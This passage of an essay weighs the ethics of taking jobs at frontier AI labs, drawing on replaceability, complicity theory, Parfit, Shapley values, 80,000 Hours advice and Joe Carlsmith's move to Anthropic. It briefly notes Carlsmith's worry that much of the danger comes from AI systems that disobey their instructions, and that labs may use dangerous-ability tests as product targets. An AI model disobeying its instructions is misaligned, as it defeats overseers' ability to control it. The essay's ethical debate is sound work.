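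MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but thinks most people considering controversial careers are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against finance or petrochemicals, and young people may still be deciding what they believe. Others have commitments that rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because such work usually makes climate change worse. If taking the job and donating the salary would reduce climate change overall, MacAskill thinks integrity requires the campaigner to drop the objection.

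MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism and his job at his family's firm, but kept working there to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by refusing to work there.

This works for Engels because he mainly wanted to bring about a result, the victory of communism, and the job helped to pay for it. It works less well for somebody who is committed to not doing a certain thing. A pacifist who refuses to kill hasn't made a mistake just because one killing would prevent two others. Williams saw this difficulty in Jim's case, and asked how far a person's objection to killing is an objection to people being killed.

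AI researchers could ask themselves the same question. If a researcher cares about reducing the chance of a catastrophe, a job at a frontier lab may serve that aim, and MacAskill's reply applies. If they think nobody should build frontier AI systems until someone can show that the systems are safe, helping to build them violates that conviction even if the lab would build them anyway. Someone can hold the second view without misunderstanding the first. However, George's job served his cause only by keeping out someone worse, while a safety researcher may spend the whole day working on theirs. The comparison with George is therefore weaker for someone who studies how to control models than for someone who trains them.

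### Whether refusing is self-indulgent

Glover thought Williams gave integrity too much weight. He named the attitude behind it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover argued that someone who follows this principle when the consequences favour taking the job avoids doing the harmful work themselves but is likely to leave other people worse off. He compared them to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold to escape too, she kicks them and shouts that it's her onion, and the onion breaks.

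Glover would forgive Jim for saying that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, because that would show an admirable trait that was too strong in him. But if Jim cited Bernard Williams's article and said he had to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, he would deserve the comparison with the old woman.

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams replied that this accusation is about motives. Someone who gives is self-indulgent if they think about how generous they are being rather than what the other person needs. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about being good utilitarians than about the people they help. On his account, people with integrity act on what they care about most deeply, and integrity is not itself a motive. George can therefore refuse because he hates chemical weapons, without thinking about his own purity.

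Williams's reply answers the charge of vanity well, but it doesn't show that refusing is right. George could refuse out of a sincere hatred of chemical weapons, and the other chemist could still make them deadlier. Glover also separated judging acts from judging people, so he could admire someone's honesty or hatred of killing and still think it had led them to the wrong decision.

Williams thought this separation was harder to maintain than it seems. If it is good that some people have firm convictions, those people will sometimes act on them when a utilitarian calculation favours something else, because nobody can have firm convictions and also drop them whenever the calculation requires it. This matters in practice to labs, which employ safety researchers partly to object when a model looks dangerous. A researcher is not much use for this if they withdraw every objection on hearing that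 a rival would release the model anyway.

### When Glover would accept the excuse

Glover still thought the weapons scientist should usually refuse, because the argument that "someone else will do it" leaves out some effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, whereas another applicant who missed out on the job might not care whether their next project was useful. Refusing on principle might also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues. Other applicants who missed out wouldn't have this influence, since they would only complain about the shortage of jobs. A scientist who took the job could still campaign against such research, but would look like a hypocrite.

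A well-known AI researcher who publicly turns down a frontier lab could have this kind of influence, but someone who quietly declines an interview probably won't. Safety researchers also differ from Glover's scientist in that the job they decline may be the most useful work open to them. The same side effects can therefore favour refusing in one case and accepting in another.

Glover admitted that the side effects could be too weak to matter. His example was a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, which is close to George's situation. If nothing else counts against the job, Glover thought we should accept that taking it makes no difference and stop looking for another reason to forbid it. He argued that asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same answer, because a full description of "the same" has to include the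 fact that another qualified person would take the job. He also rejected absolute bans on particular kinds of work, because he saw no way to decide which kinds to ban without appealing to consequences, intuition or authority.

Glover's last conclusion was that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it, though he thought such cases would be rare. He was responding to the worry that most people don't reason very subtly and tend to favour their own interests, so a rule that permits harm when it makes no difference could do great damage if everyone adopted it. By contrast, 80,000 Hours in its early days sometimes used a simple version of the argument in public as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The temptation to use it that way is strong at a frontier lab, because the job a researcher hopes to excuse may also be the best paid and most interesting one they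 will ever get.

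## Complicity in what a group does

Glover thought it was not wrong for a scientist to take a weapons job if refusing it would change nothing. Most people would hesitate to say the same of a getaway driver, even if three other drivers had volunteered and the robbery would have gone ahead anyway. The driver still took part in the robbery and shares responsibility for it.

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others carry out. A person becomes complicit by knowingly contributing to the wrong or taking part in it, and philosophers disagree about which of these matters. If taking part is enough, an AI researcher can't escape responsibility by arguing that someone else would have taken the job. If the size of the contribution matters too, being replaceable may reduce the researcher's responsibility without removing it.

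People can be complicit only in wrongdoing. Anyone who thinks a frontier developer acts rightly, perhaps because a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer, will therefore think its employees aren't complicit. Suppose, then, that a lab wrongs people when it builds and releases models whose dangers it can't control.

### Kutz on taking part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) about harms that many people cause together. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which hundreds of planes took part. The firestorm would have killed about as many people if any one crew had stayed home, so each airman could say that he had made no difference. Levine suggests in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that cases like this probably account for most of the world's evils.

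Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, holds that people who intentionally participate in what others do are accountable for it. They are accountable for the harm the group does "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz rejects the Individual Difference Principle, which holds people accountable for a harm only if something they did made a difference to whether it happened.

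A person is connected to a group by an intention to do their part in something the group does. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", although neither purchase was a picnic by itself. In the same way, an engineer who writes training code at OpenAI intends it to work as part of a larger model. For Kutz, that intention is enough to make the engineer complicit, no matter how many other people applied for the job.

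Employees often reply that they don't share the company's aims. Kutz considers an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike what the company does, but still takes part in it by continuing to work there. In another of Kutz's examples, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university lab funded by the Defense Department. She researches technology that the military will probably use in weapons. She says that she just works there, but Kutz thinks her work makes sense only as part of the department's project.

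A safety researcher who says "I only work on alignment" sounds a lot like Miriam, whose research serves the purpose that troubles her. But a safety researcher's job may be to find reasons not to release a model, which is harder to describe as doing one's part in releasing it.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on what employees could believe about themselves, because some people are very good at self-deception. She would ask whether an employee's description of the job makes sense given the organisation's defining rules and aims. A researcher might describe the job as making sure nothing dangerous reaches the public. If the company never lets safety findings delay a release, that description is wrong, even if the researcher sincerely believes it.

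### Whether complicity needs a causal link

Kutz (2007) argued in *Causeless complicity* that people can be complicit without causing anything. His main example is the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending abusive interrogation after the September 11 attacks. He thought that many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign off, but that they were complicit anyway.

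Kutz also discusses a New Zealand man named Larkin, who overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and decided to keep watch outside without telling them. Larkin arrived too late to be an accomplice to the burglary. Kutz argues that Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even if another lookout had shouted a warning first. Causation still matters on this view, because the law punishes the kinds of help that tend to make crimes more likely. But a court doesn't have to find that the help made a difference in a particular case.

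Gardner (2007) disagrees in *Complicity and Causality*. He finds it puzzling that someone could be complicit in a wrong without affecting it at all. In his view, accomplices do make a difference, through what the main wrongdoer does. According to Kutz, Gardner would say that a burglary with a lookout's help is a different burglary from the one that would have happened without it. Kutz answers that lending the burglar a red shirt also changes which burglary takes place, without contributing to it.

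Most AI lab employees contribute much more than someone who lends a shirt. An engineer who wrote the code that trained a model helped create it, even if somebody else would have written similar code. The dispute matters more for a researcher whose method the lab abandoned before training began. That researcher took part in the project, which may be enough for complicity on Kutz's view, but contributed nothing to the model the lab built.

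### How degrees of complicity work

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. Chiara Lepora has worked for the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher.

Lepora and Goodin think Kutz confuses participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. In their view, people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to another person's wrong, and know or should have known both that they were contributing and that it was wrong. Contributors don't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. A company that knowingly sells chips to a reckless lab could therefore be complicit even if it takes no part in the lab's work.

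In another respect their standard is stricter than Kutz's. Their short summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), requires a contribution that is at least potentially causal. A back-up assassin who never needs to fire meets this standard, because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. Each member of a firing squad whose bullets all hit the victim's heart at once also meets it.

Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution partly by its centrality, which is the share of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the person's act would be necessary. Suppose a lab goes on to train a dangerous model. If there was a 95% chance that it would have managed this without a particular engineer, the engineer's centrality is 0.05. On their account, being replaceable therefore reduces the engineer's complicity, but eliminates it only if replacement was certain. On Kutz's account,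 replaceability doesn't affect whether the engineer is complicit.

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their formula for blame as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- Badness is how bad the main wrong is.
- Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. If any of these is missing, the score is zero, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame.
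- Contribution depends on centrality, on how close the act is to the wrong in the chain of events, and on whether anyone could reverse it. It also depends on when the act happened, whether the person helped to make the plan, and how closely they adjusted their work to it.
- Shared purpose is how far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants.

### Three people at a lab

Lepora and Goodin don't say what numbers to use for people at AI companies, so any scores are guesses. The scores used here are 1 for badness and 0.9 for everyone's responsibility, since they all chose well-paid jobs and know about the dangers.

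A pretraining engineer helps create the model, but colleagues could often do the same work, and several more decisions are made between training and release. The engineer wants the model to be as capable as possible. This aim overlaps with the one that makes the lab dangerous, even though it isn't a wish to hurt anyone.

An alignment researcher whose methods go into a lab's products makes its models easier to sell, even if the researcher cares very little about whether the lab stays ahead. If the researcher also publishes the methods, nobody can take them back.

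An evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities and can delay their release. An evaluator who delays a dangerous model contributes little to the lab's wrongdoing, although the testing may still reassure customers. Approving the model contributes more, because the lab needed the approval and few steps separate it from the harm.

| Person | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
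| Pretraining engineer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Alignment researcher | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Evaluator who delays the release | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Evaluator who approves it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |

The evaluator's power to stop a release can make them the least or nearly the most blameworthy of the three. The alignment researcher's score is also uncertain. If Habryka was right that companies need RLHF to sell a chatbot that doesn't threaten its users, a researcher who provides something similar might deserve a contribution score of 0.6, and their blame would then be 0.63, the same as the engineer's.

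A researcher who sincerely thinks the lab is acting rightly might claim a responsibility score of zero. Lepora and Goodin would ask what the researcher could and should have found out. That test makes it hard for someone who works on AI risk to plead ignorance, but knowing all the arguments and disagreeing with the critics is different from never having looked into them.

As Reagle writes it, the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness. This is odd, because wanting what the wrongdoer wants then adds the same blame whether the wrong is a parking offence or a catastrophe. The formula also leaves out the good that the alignment researcher does, because Lepora and Goodin weigh that separately.

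### When everyone can be replaced

Suppose a lab's 1,000 employees build a model that causes serious harm, and the lab could have replaced any one of them. Each can truthfully say that the lab would have built the model without them. If people do wrong only when they make a difference, none of the employees has done anything wrong, even though together they caused the harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit addressed this problem in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984). In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither man made a difference to whether Parfit died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell, 2021) discusses the other mistakes Parfit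 identified, which include ignoring small chances and ignoring small or imperceptible effects.

The example of the harmless torturers illustrates the last of these. At first, each torturer turns a switch many times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

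Other philosophers questioned whether Parfit could appeal to sets of acts. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's argument that this appeal commits Parfit to saying that mere participation can matter morally, which Parfit had reasons to deny. The article defends a reading that avoids the problem.

By then, Parfit had already changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake had been his own, and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. Each torturer inflicts a tiny amount of pain on a great many people, which adds up to as much as before. The two gunmen need a different explanation:

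- If each man thought he might be the only one to shoot, he was trying to kill, and that is enough to make his act wrong.
- If they agreed to shoot together, each made the other more likely to do it, so the agreement made a difference.
- If there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot, neither made the outcome worse. Whether they deserve blame then depends on their motives.

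Venkatesh (2023) writes in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* that "small effects are still effects," and Parfit also suggests a way to take them seriously by imagining them all concentrated on one person. The researcher whose 14 minutes of spillover caused 80 expected deaths, spread over everyone alive, could imagine imposing the whole risk on 80 particular people. The total is the same, but it is harder to dismiss.

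Another of Parfit's examples challenges the idea that taking part matters in itself. A torturer's nephew visits and is allowed to press the button. The machines are already half primed, but the nephew doesn't know whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed them. The victims suffer the same extra pain either way, and Parfit thinks the moral objection to pressing the button is the same. Similarly, if a researcher brings dangerous AI forward by a day, doing so causes as much harm whether the rest of the progress came from colleagues or from cheaper chips.

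On Parfit's later view, a perfectly replaceable employee has an excuse that Kutz would reject. Parfit imagines people filling a cart with water for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives every man another drop, but a pint added to a full cart overflows and helps nobody. Similarly, a researcher makes no difference if a replacement would have done exactly the same work. The market model suggests that researchers at labs are rarely this replaceable, because each entrant usually adds part of a job to the total.

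### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks an act can be useful without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016), she describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards electing Hillary Clinton, without supposing that it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right. As *What Is the Point of Helping?* explains, an act can contribute to an outcome without being superfluous, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

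On Nefsky's account, an act can help to bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A vote for Clinton can help as long as she might lose for lack of votes. By the same reasoning, refusing a job can help to slow a lab down if a slowdown is possible but might not happen because too few people refuse. If almost nobody else will ever refuse, the lab won't slow down, so refusing can't help to slow it.

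Nefsky has to explain why helping matters to someone who cares only about the result. If the slowdown could fail for lack of one more refusal, that refusal has a chance of making a difference, and an ordinary expected value calculation already counts it. If one more refusal has no chance of changing anything, it isn't clear what the person has achieved by helping. Reasons to help also seem to vary in strength. A researcher choosing between campaigning for a new law and refusing a job needs to know which is likely to do more good, not just that both would help.

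Nefsky also doubts that an appeal to participation can replace an explanation of how an individual's act can matter to the outcome. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023), she argues that people need this explanation first, and that moral considerations about taking part can then build on it. This is a problem for using Kutz's principle to explain why a single employee should leave, since an employee who thinks leaving is pointless may not be moved by hearing that staying is participation.

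Chappell argues that a group cannot be powerful if its members are powerless. Suppose a lab has 1,000 posts and 1,600 people who could fill them equally well, so it can lose 600 before any post stays empty. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell compares this kind of surplus with the number of people who might act on moral grounds. If only 500 people would refuse, the whole group is as powerless as each of its members. If 1,000 might refuse, nobody can be very confident that 600 or fewer will, so each refusal has a chance of leaving a post empty.

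With these numbers, the individual's expected effect can equal the group's average effect. If all 1,000 refuse, the lab fills 600 posts and leaves 400 empty, an average of 0.4 per refusal. Suppose instead that one person is deciding alone, and the number of others who will refuse is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. There is a 40% chance that at least 600 others refuse, in which case one more refusal leaves one more post empty, so the expected effect of refusing is also 0.4 of a post.

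The answer depends heavily on how many others are likely to refuse. If surveys or asking around suggest that 50 people will refuse, a single refusal has almost no chance of leaving a post empty. Chappell's argument implies that the relevant group is those 50, who can't leave any posts empty either. The other 950 could make a difference by changing their minds, but the person deciding doesn't control them.

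### When the choice is a policy

Some people do make decisions for a large group. A careers organisation that advises 1,000 people to stay away from a lab can't excuse itself by saying that each of them was replaceable. Its choice affects all 1,000 applicants, so it should compare the outcome in which 400 posts are empty with the one in which none are. This is a stronger version of Remmelt Ellen's point about organisations that send idealistic applicants to AI companies. The market formula gives each person roughly the same effect when few people leave, but the effect can grow as a lab runs out of good applicants.

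A policy of refusing can also do harm that one refusal doesn't. If there are 600 spare applicants for capabilities jobs but only 50 for safety jobs, a boycott by 1,000 safety-minded people could leave the lab almost as fast as before and much less careful. Both the acceleration and the safety work are less replaceable when we consider the whole group rather than one person.

An individual has a different problem, because others may not go along. Parfit's draft discusses a kind of case that could arise with two safety researchers. If both refuse, the lab has to slow down. If both join, they make its work somewhat safer. If only one joins, the lab keeps going with a safety team that is too small to do much:

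| | The other refuses | The other joins |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | Best | Bad |
| You join | Bad | Second-best |

If the other researcher is certain to join, you should join too, although it would have been better if you had both refused. Parfit would say that neither of you individually acts wrongly, but that together you could have done better. He warns against asking only what would happen if everyone did the same, because ignoring what other people will actually do can be disastrous. The two researchers should talk to each other before deciding.

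With thousands of people, that takes organisation. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn argues that when many people's acts combine to cause serious harm, individuals have a duty to help create bodies that can reliably prevent it. In the meantime, she argues, they also have a duty to hold back if doing so could help prevent the harm. AI researchers could, for example, sign a pledge to refuse that takes effect only when 700 people have signed. In the earlier example, that would leave 100 posts empty. If too few people signed, nobody would have given up a useful safety job for nothing.

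### Sharing out the effect

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that counterfactual impact can give strange totals when several people act together. Each person may be able to claim the whole result, as when a company needed both of its founders, or nobody may be able to claim any of it.

Shapley values instead divide the total among the members. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists several advantages, including that the shares add up to the total and that people who contribute the same amount get equal credit.

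Suppose a founder and at least one of two equally good engineers, Ana and Ben, can bring AI forward by 30 days. A second engineer adds nothing. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Who adds the 30 days |
|---|---|
| Founder, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Founder, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, founder, Ben | Founder |
| Ben, founder, Ana | Founder |
| Ana, Ben, founder | Founder |
| Ben, Ana, founder | Founder |

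The founder makes the difference in four of the six orders, so the founder's Shapley value is 20 days. Ana and Ben get 5 days each. The founder's counterfactual impact is 30 days, while each engineer's is zero because either could do without the other. If Ben didn't exist, Ana and the founder would each have a counterfactual impact of 30 days, for a total of 60, and a Shapley value of 15 days.

Shapley values therefore give a replaceable employee some of the responsibility, which fits the idea that taking part matters. But the amount depends on whom the calculation includes. Suppose Ben applied for the job but didn't get it. Including him assigns him 5 days of acceleration, although he did none of the work. Leaving him out triples Ana's share, although her work is the same.

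Shapley values can also lead people to make bad decisions. Parfit imagined two rescue missions to argue against crediting each rescuer with an equal part of the lives saved, which Carter calls the share-of-the-total view in *Dilemmas*. In the first, any four of five people can save 100 trapped miners, and you are one of the five. You could instead save ten other people by yourself. Your Shapley value for helping with the miners is 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would save the miners without you, so if you help them, ten people die whom you could have saved.

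In Parfit's other mission, only four people, including you, can save the hundred, and all four are needed. You could instead save 50 others alone. Your Shapley value for the joint rescue is 25, so if you went by Shapley values you might leave, and the hundred would die. Choosing by counterfactual impact gives the right answer in both missions. You would save the ten in the first, because joining adds nothing, and the hundred in the other.

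Shapley values are therefore better for sharing out credit or blame afterwards than for choosing a job. But counterfactual reasoning can also fail. If each of the five rescuers in the first mission assumes that the other four will save the miners, all five may leave. Rescuers who can agree on a plan avoid this by comparing the results of different plans for the whole group. When the group makes a single choice together, its Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact, because there is nobody else to share the credit with.

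### Compromise and clean hands

Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, and think it can be right to contribute to a wrong if that is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their main example is the refugee camps that formed after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Aid workers kept refugees alive there, but people who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and took some of the aid.

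They still want people to admit that they are contributing to a wrong, rather than deny it because their intentions are good. A safety researcher who accepts that their methods help a reckless lab has a reason to keep that help as small as possible, perhaps by avoiding projects that mainly improve products. Kutz, too, thinks people can answer for their part in a wrong by committing to do better.

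Replaceability makes it harder to defend joining a lab as a necessary compromise. If somebody else would have done the safety work equally well, or the researcher could have done it at a university, joining the lab wasn't necessary to achieve the good. A researcher who uses this defence is therefore claiming to be hard to replace, at least on the safety side.

Someone who refuses to take part in order to keep their hands clean may be accused of self-indulgence, a charge Williams tried to answer. Gardner has some sympathy with the charge. He thinks everyone should care about preventing wrongs, whoever would commit them, so it looks squeamish to care more about one's own wrongs just because they are one's own. But he also thinks there is a practical reason to attend to one's own conduct first, because people can usually control it better than anyone else's. An engineer can make sure not to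 train a dangerous model, but may have little chance of stopping colleagues from doing so.

That reason is weaker for people with real influence over what others do, such as Williams's Jim or an evaluator who can delay a release. If the evaluator resigns to avoid being part of a dangerous lab, and the lab appoints a replacement who approves everything, the evaluator is less complicit in what the lab does, but everyone else is at greater risk.

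The charge of self-indulgence is unfair to someone who refuses as part of a campaign large enough to slow a lab, because that person is trying to change what happens. The charge can also apply to people who stay. A researcher who enjoys being the responsible person at a lab, but has no evidence of ever changing a decision there, may also be protecting their self-image.

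## Joining, staying at and supporting a frontier developer

80,000 Hours now gives replaceability very little weight in its advice on working at frontier AI companies. It published the advice in June 2023 and revised it heavily in August 2024, because events of the previous year had made it more worried about people working there. Between that revision and September 2026 it made only minor changes, and it still described the leading companies as they were in summer 2024.

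80,000 Hours' verdict on working at a frontier developer is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and governance, partly because labs find them hard to fill. It thinks most other jobs there, including those in sales and HR, mainly speed up AI development, and it suggests avoiding them unless you trust the company's leaders a great deal.

80,000 Hours responds to the replaceability argument by saying that someone who gets an offer will probably do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. This response is more convincing for a senior post than for the last place in a large intake, where 80,000 Hours' simulation of hiring rounds found little difference between candidates ranked next to each other.

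It also argues, citing the labs' high pay and fast hiring, that more talent means more work gets done, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to matter much. But leaving replaceability out can give the wrong answer if the spillover from a safety job is much easier to replace than the safety work.

The last reply is that, by common-sense morality, you shouldn't do a job you believe is harmful overall, even if someone else certainly would. This is a good reason to turn down such a job, but it doesn't help a safety researcher work out whether the job is harmful, which depends partly on how much acceleration to count.

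### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full. Three were strongly against taking such jobs, and a fourth recommended scepticism by default. Three were fairly relaxed about it, and four thought it depended on the job or the project.

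One of the relaxed experts pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by about a six-thousandth. If everyone contributed equally, that person would add about an hour and a half of progress a year. This differs slightly from the replaceability argument because it relies only on one person's share being small, not on someone else doing the same work.

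The average NeurIPS author's contribution is a poor guide to what a frontier lab employee adds, since many of those authors work on other things. Another expert, who opposed taking such jobs, said that the best researchers and engineers account for a large part of progress. Someone contributing a hundred times the average would bring AI forward by about six days a year. 80,000 Hours is wary of the small-share argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but it doesn't say the argument is always wrong.

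Much of the disagreement is about the value of time rather than who else would do the work. The expert with the NeurIPS figure didn't think losing time now would reduce safety much. One of the opponents thought some safety problems would take years to solve however good the AI systems were. In their example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years after it arrives. People could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half, and each year of acceleration would leave them one year less to do it.

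Only one expert mentioned that some capabilities work has less effect than it seems to because other people might be about to produce the same result. Another suggested that employees could avoid causing the accelerations that are hardest to replace by keeping to themselves a brilliant idea that would bring AGI forward by six months. The same expert thought a capabilities job at a large lab was worth taking if it let someone build trust between labs. A 1% reduction in one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it would be enough, while 0.1% might not be. This seems hard to measure, and the expert advised people who couldn't judge it to stay out of capabilities research altogether.

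### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought that companies like Anthropic were building technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

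Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought that deciding what values a superhuman AI should have was an unprecedented problem, and that his background especially suited him to it. He also wanted to see how a lab works after years of writing about labs from outside. He acknowledged the serious objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well people write them. His reasons for joining have little to do with how easily Anthropic could have hired someone else.

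Replaceability matters much more to Carlsmith's view of Anthropic. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justified the risk of building it with current knowledge. He thought the only viable justification was that someone else might build it instead, though he added that people can misuse this argument, for example because they want to be part of the action. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic. He noted that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing elsewhere, and he was less sure of the answer than he wanted to be.

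Carlsmith also considered whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by continuing but all would be better off if everyone stopped. On some theories of rational choice, Anthropic should then act as it wants every lab to act, and stop. He replied that some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice isn't linked to theirs in the way required for this argument to work. This is a reason not to shut down alone, but it doesn't count against an enforceable agreement, which he supports.

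He thought some people could be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. He expected employees, by default, to strengthen whatever their institution does, so someone who joins a harmful one needs a specific reason to expect a different result. His own reason was that he would work on the design of Claude's character. The same defence is much weaker for an engineer who makes training faster.

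### The case for staying out

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that even safety researchers do net harm at these labs. Ellen doubts that they can keep up, because while they look for general ways to contain AI models, other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. Studying a dangerous ability can also give colleagues ideas about how to build it. And managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work that they never agreed to do.

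The concern that people hired for safety work may end up in other roles has some support. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for risk-reducing jobs during hiring, and it tells employees to act if their job changes. Someone who relies on the replaceability argument therefore has to predict what the company will ask them to do in a year, as well as who else would have taken the original job.

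In 2025 Joe Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told software engineers never to join a frontier lab. Rogero thinks most safety work there makes larger models easier to build, or provides an excuse for building them, without solving the hard parts of alignment. For example, a lab can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target when improving its products.

Rogero also disputes the claim that a safety-minded person should fill a post because somebody worse would otherwise have it. To accept this, an engineer has to believe that they would advance capabilities no more than the other candidate, that they would make the lab safer, and that they couldn't do more good elsewhere, such as in policy. Rogero accepts that the first might be true, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on the engineer not being too good at the job. The objection to the third is fair for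 many applicants, since, as Rogero points out, anyone a lab will hire to do machine-learning research can probably do good research somewhere else.

Rogero applies different standards to benefits and harms. He argues that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve humanity's chances substantially. By the same reasoning, one more researcher is unlikely to reduce them substantially either, yet he expects joining a lab's capabilities research to be one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. His argument is stronger if safety work at labs does no good, because then even a small harm would make the job a bad one.

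### What a replacement might not do

A well-known safety researcher adds to a lab's reputation as well as its research. Ellen calls this safety-washing, and argues that it helps labs recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and attract customers. Another capable person might do the same research without improving the lab's reputation, so a well-known researcher can be harder to replace as an endorser than as a researcher. The reverse is usually true of an unknown graduate, since hardly anybody will notice where they work.

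Carlsmith accepted that people might take his move to Anthropic as a sign that he trusted the company more than he did. He tried to limit this by publishing his doubts about the company. That may have worked for people who read them, but many others will know only that a prominent critic of the industry joined it.

Well-known researchers also attract others. Carlsmith worried that Anthropic was already taking too much of the safety field's talent, which might make the field's ideas more uniform and its members less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway, because he thought he could do this particular work better there. If two researchers leave government institutes to work with somebody like him, the lab gains three safety researchers and the institutes lose two. If the lab instead hires someone who does equally good work but whom nobody follows, it gains one and the institutes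 lose none.

Staff also influence one another. A commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, so colleagues who keep warning that AI could kill everyone will gradually convince the rest. The commenter thought an engineer's warning might carry more weight than a safety researcher's, because warning people is not the engineer's job. One of 80,000 Hours' experts thought that safety researchers often do more good through their influence on a lab than through their own research.

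Anthropic is a partial test of this theory. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them well but the company was still racing to be first. Safety-minded people seem to have helped create a company whose staff take the danger seriously, but for years this did not stop it from building more powerful models. Their concern might have made Anthropic more willing to delay training in the autumn, but growing public pressure could also explain the delay.

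Labs can also influence the people who join them. One expert had noticed that people at labs tend to conclude that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that social pressure was partly responsible. Another said that new employees should keep friends who worry about AI. That expert favoured taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior, because the company is more likely to change a junior employee than the reverse.

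Only people who work at a frontier developer can make public appeals as its employees. In July 2026, 1,171 staff at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Their statement described companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked for tools that would work on all of them. One more ordinary signature would have made little difference, but if less worried people had held all of these jobs, there might have been no statement.

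This kind of influence depends on being free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that losing the ability to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. An applicant who hopes to do good by speaking out should agree with the employer on what they can say publicly before accepting a job.

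### Leaving, and being able to leave

In September 2026 Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had worked on pretraining and was leaving the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

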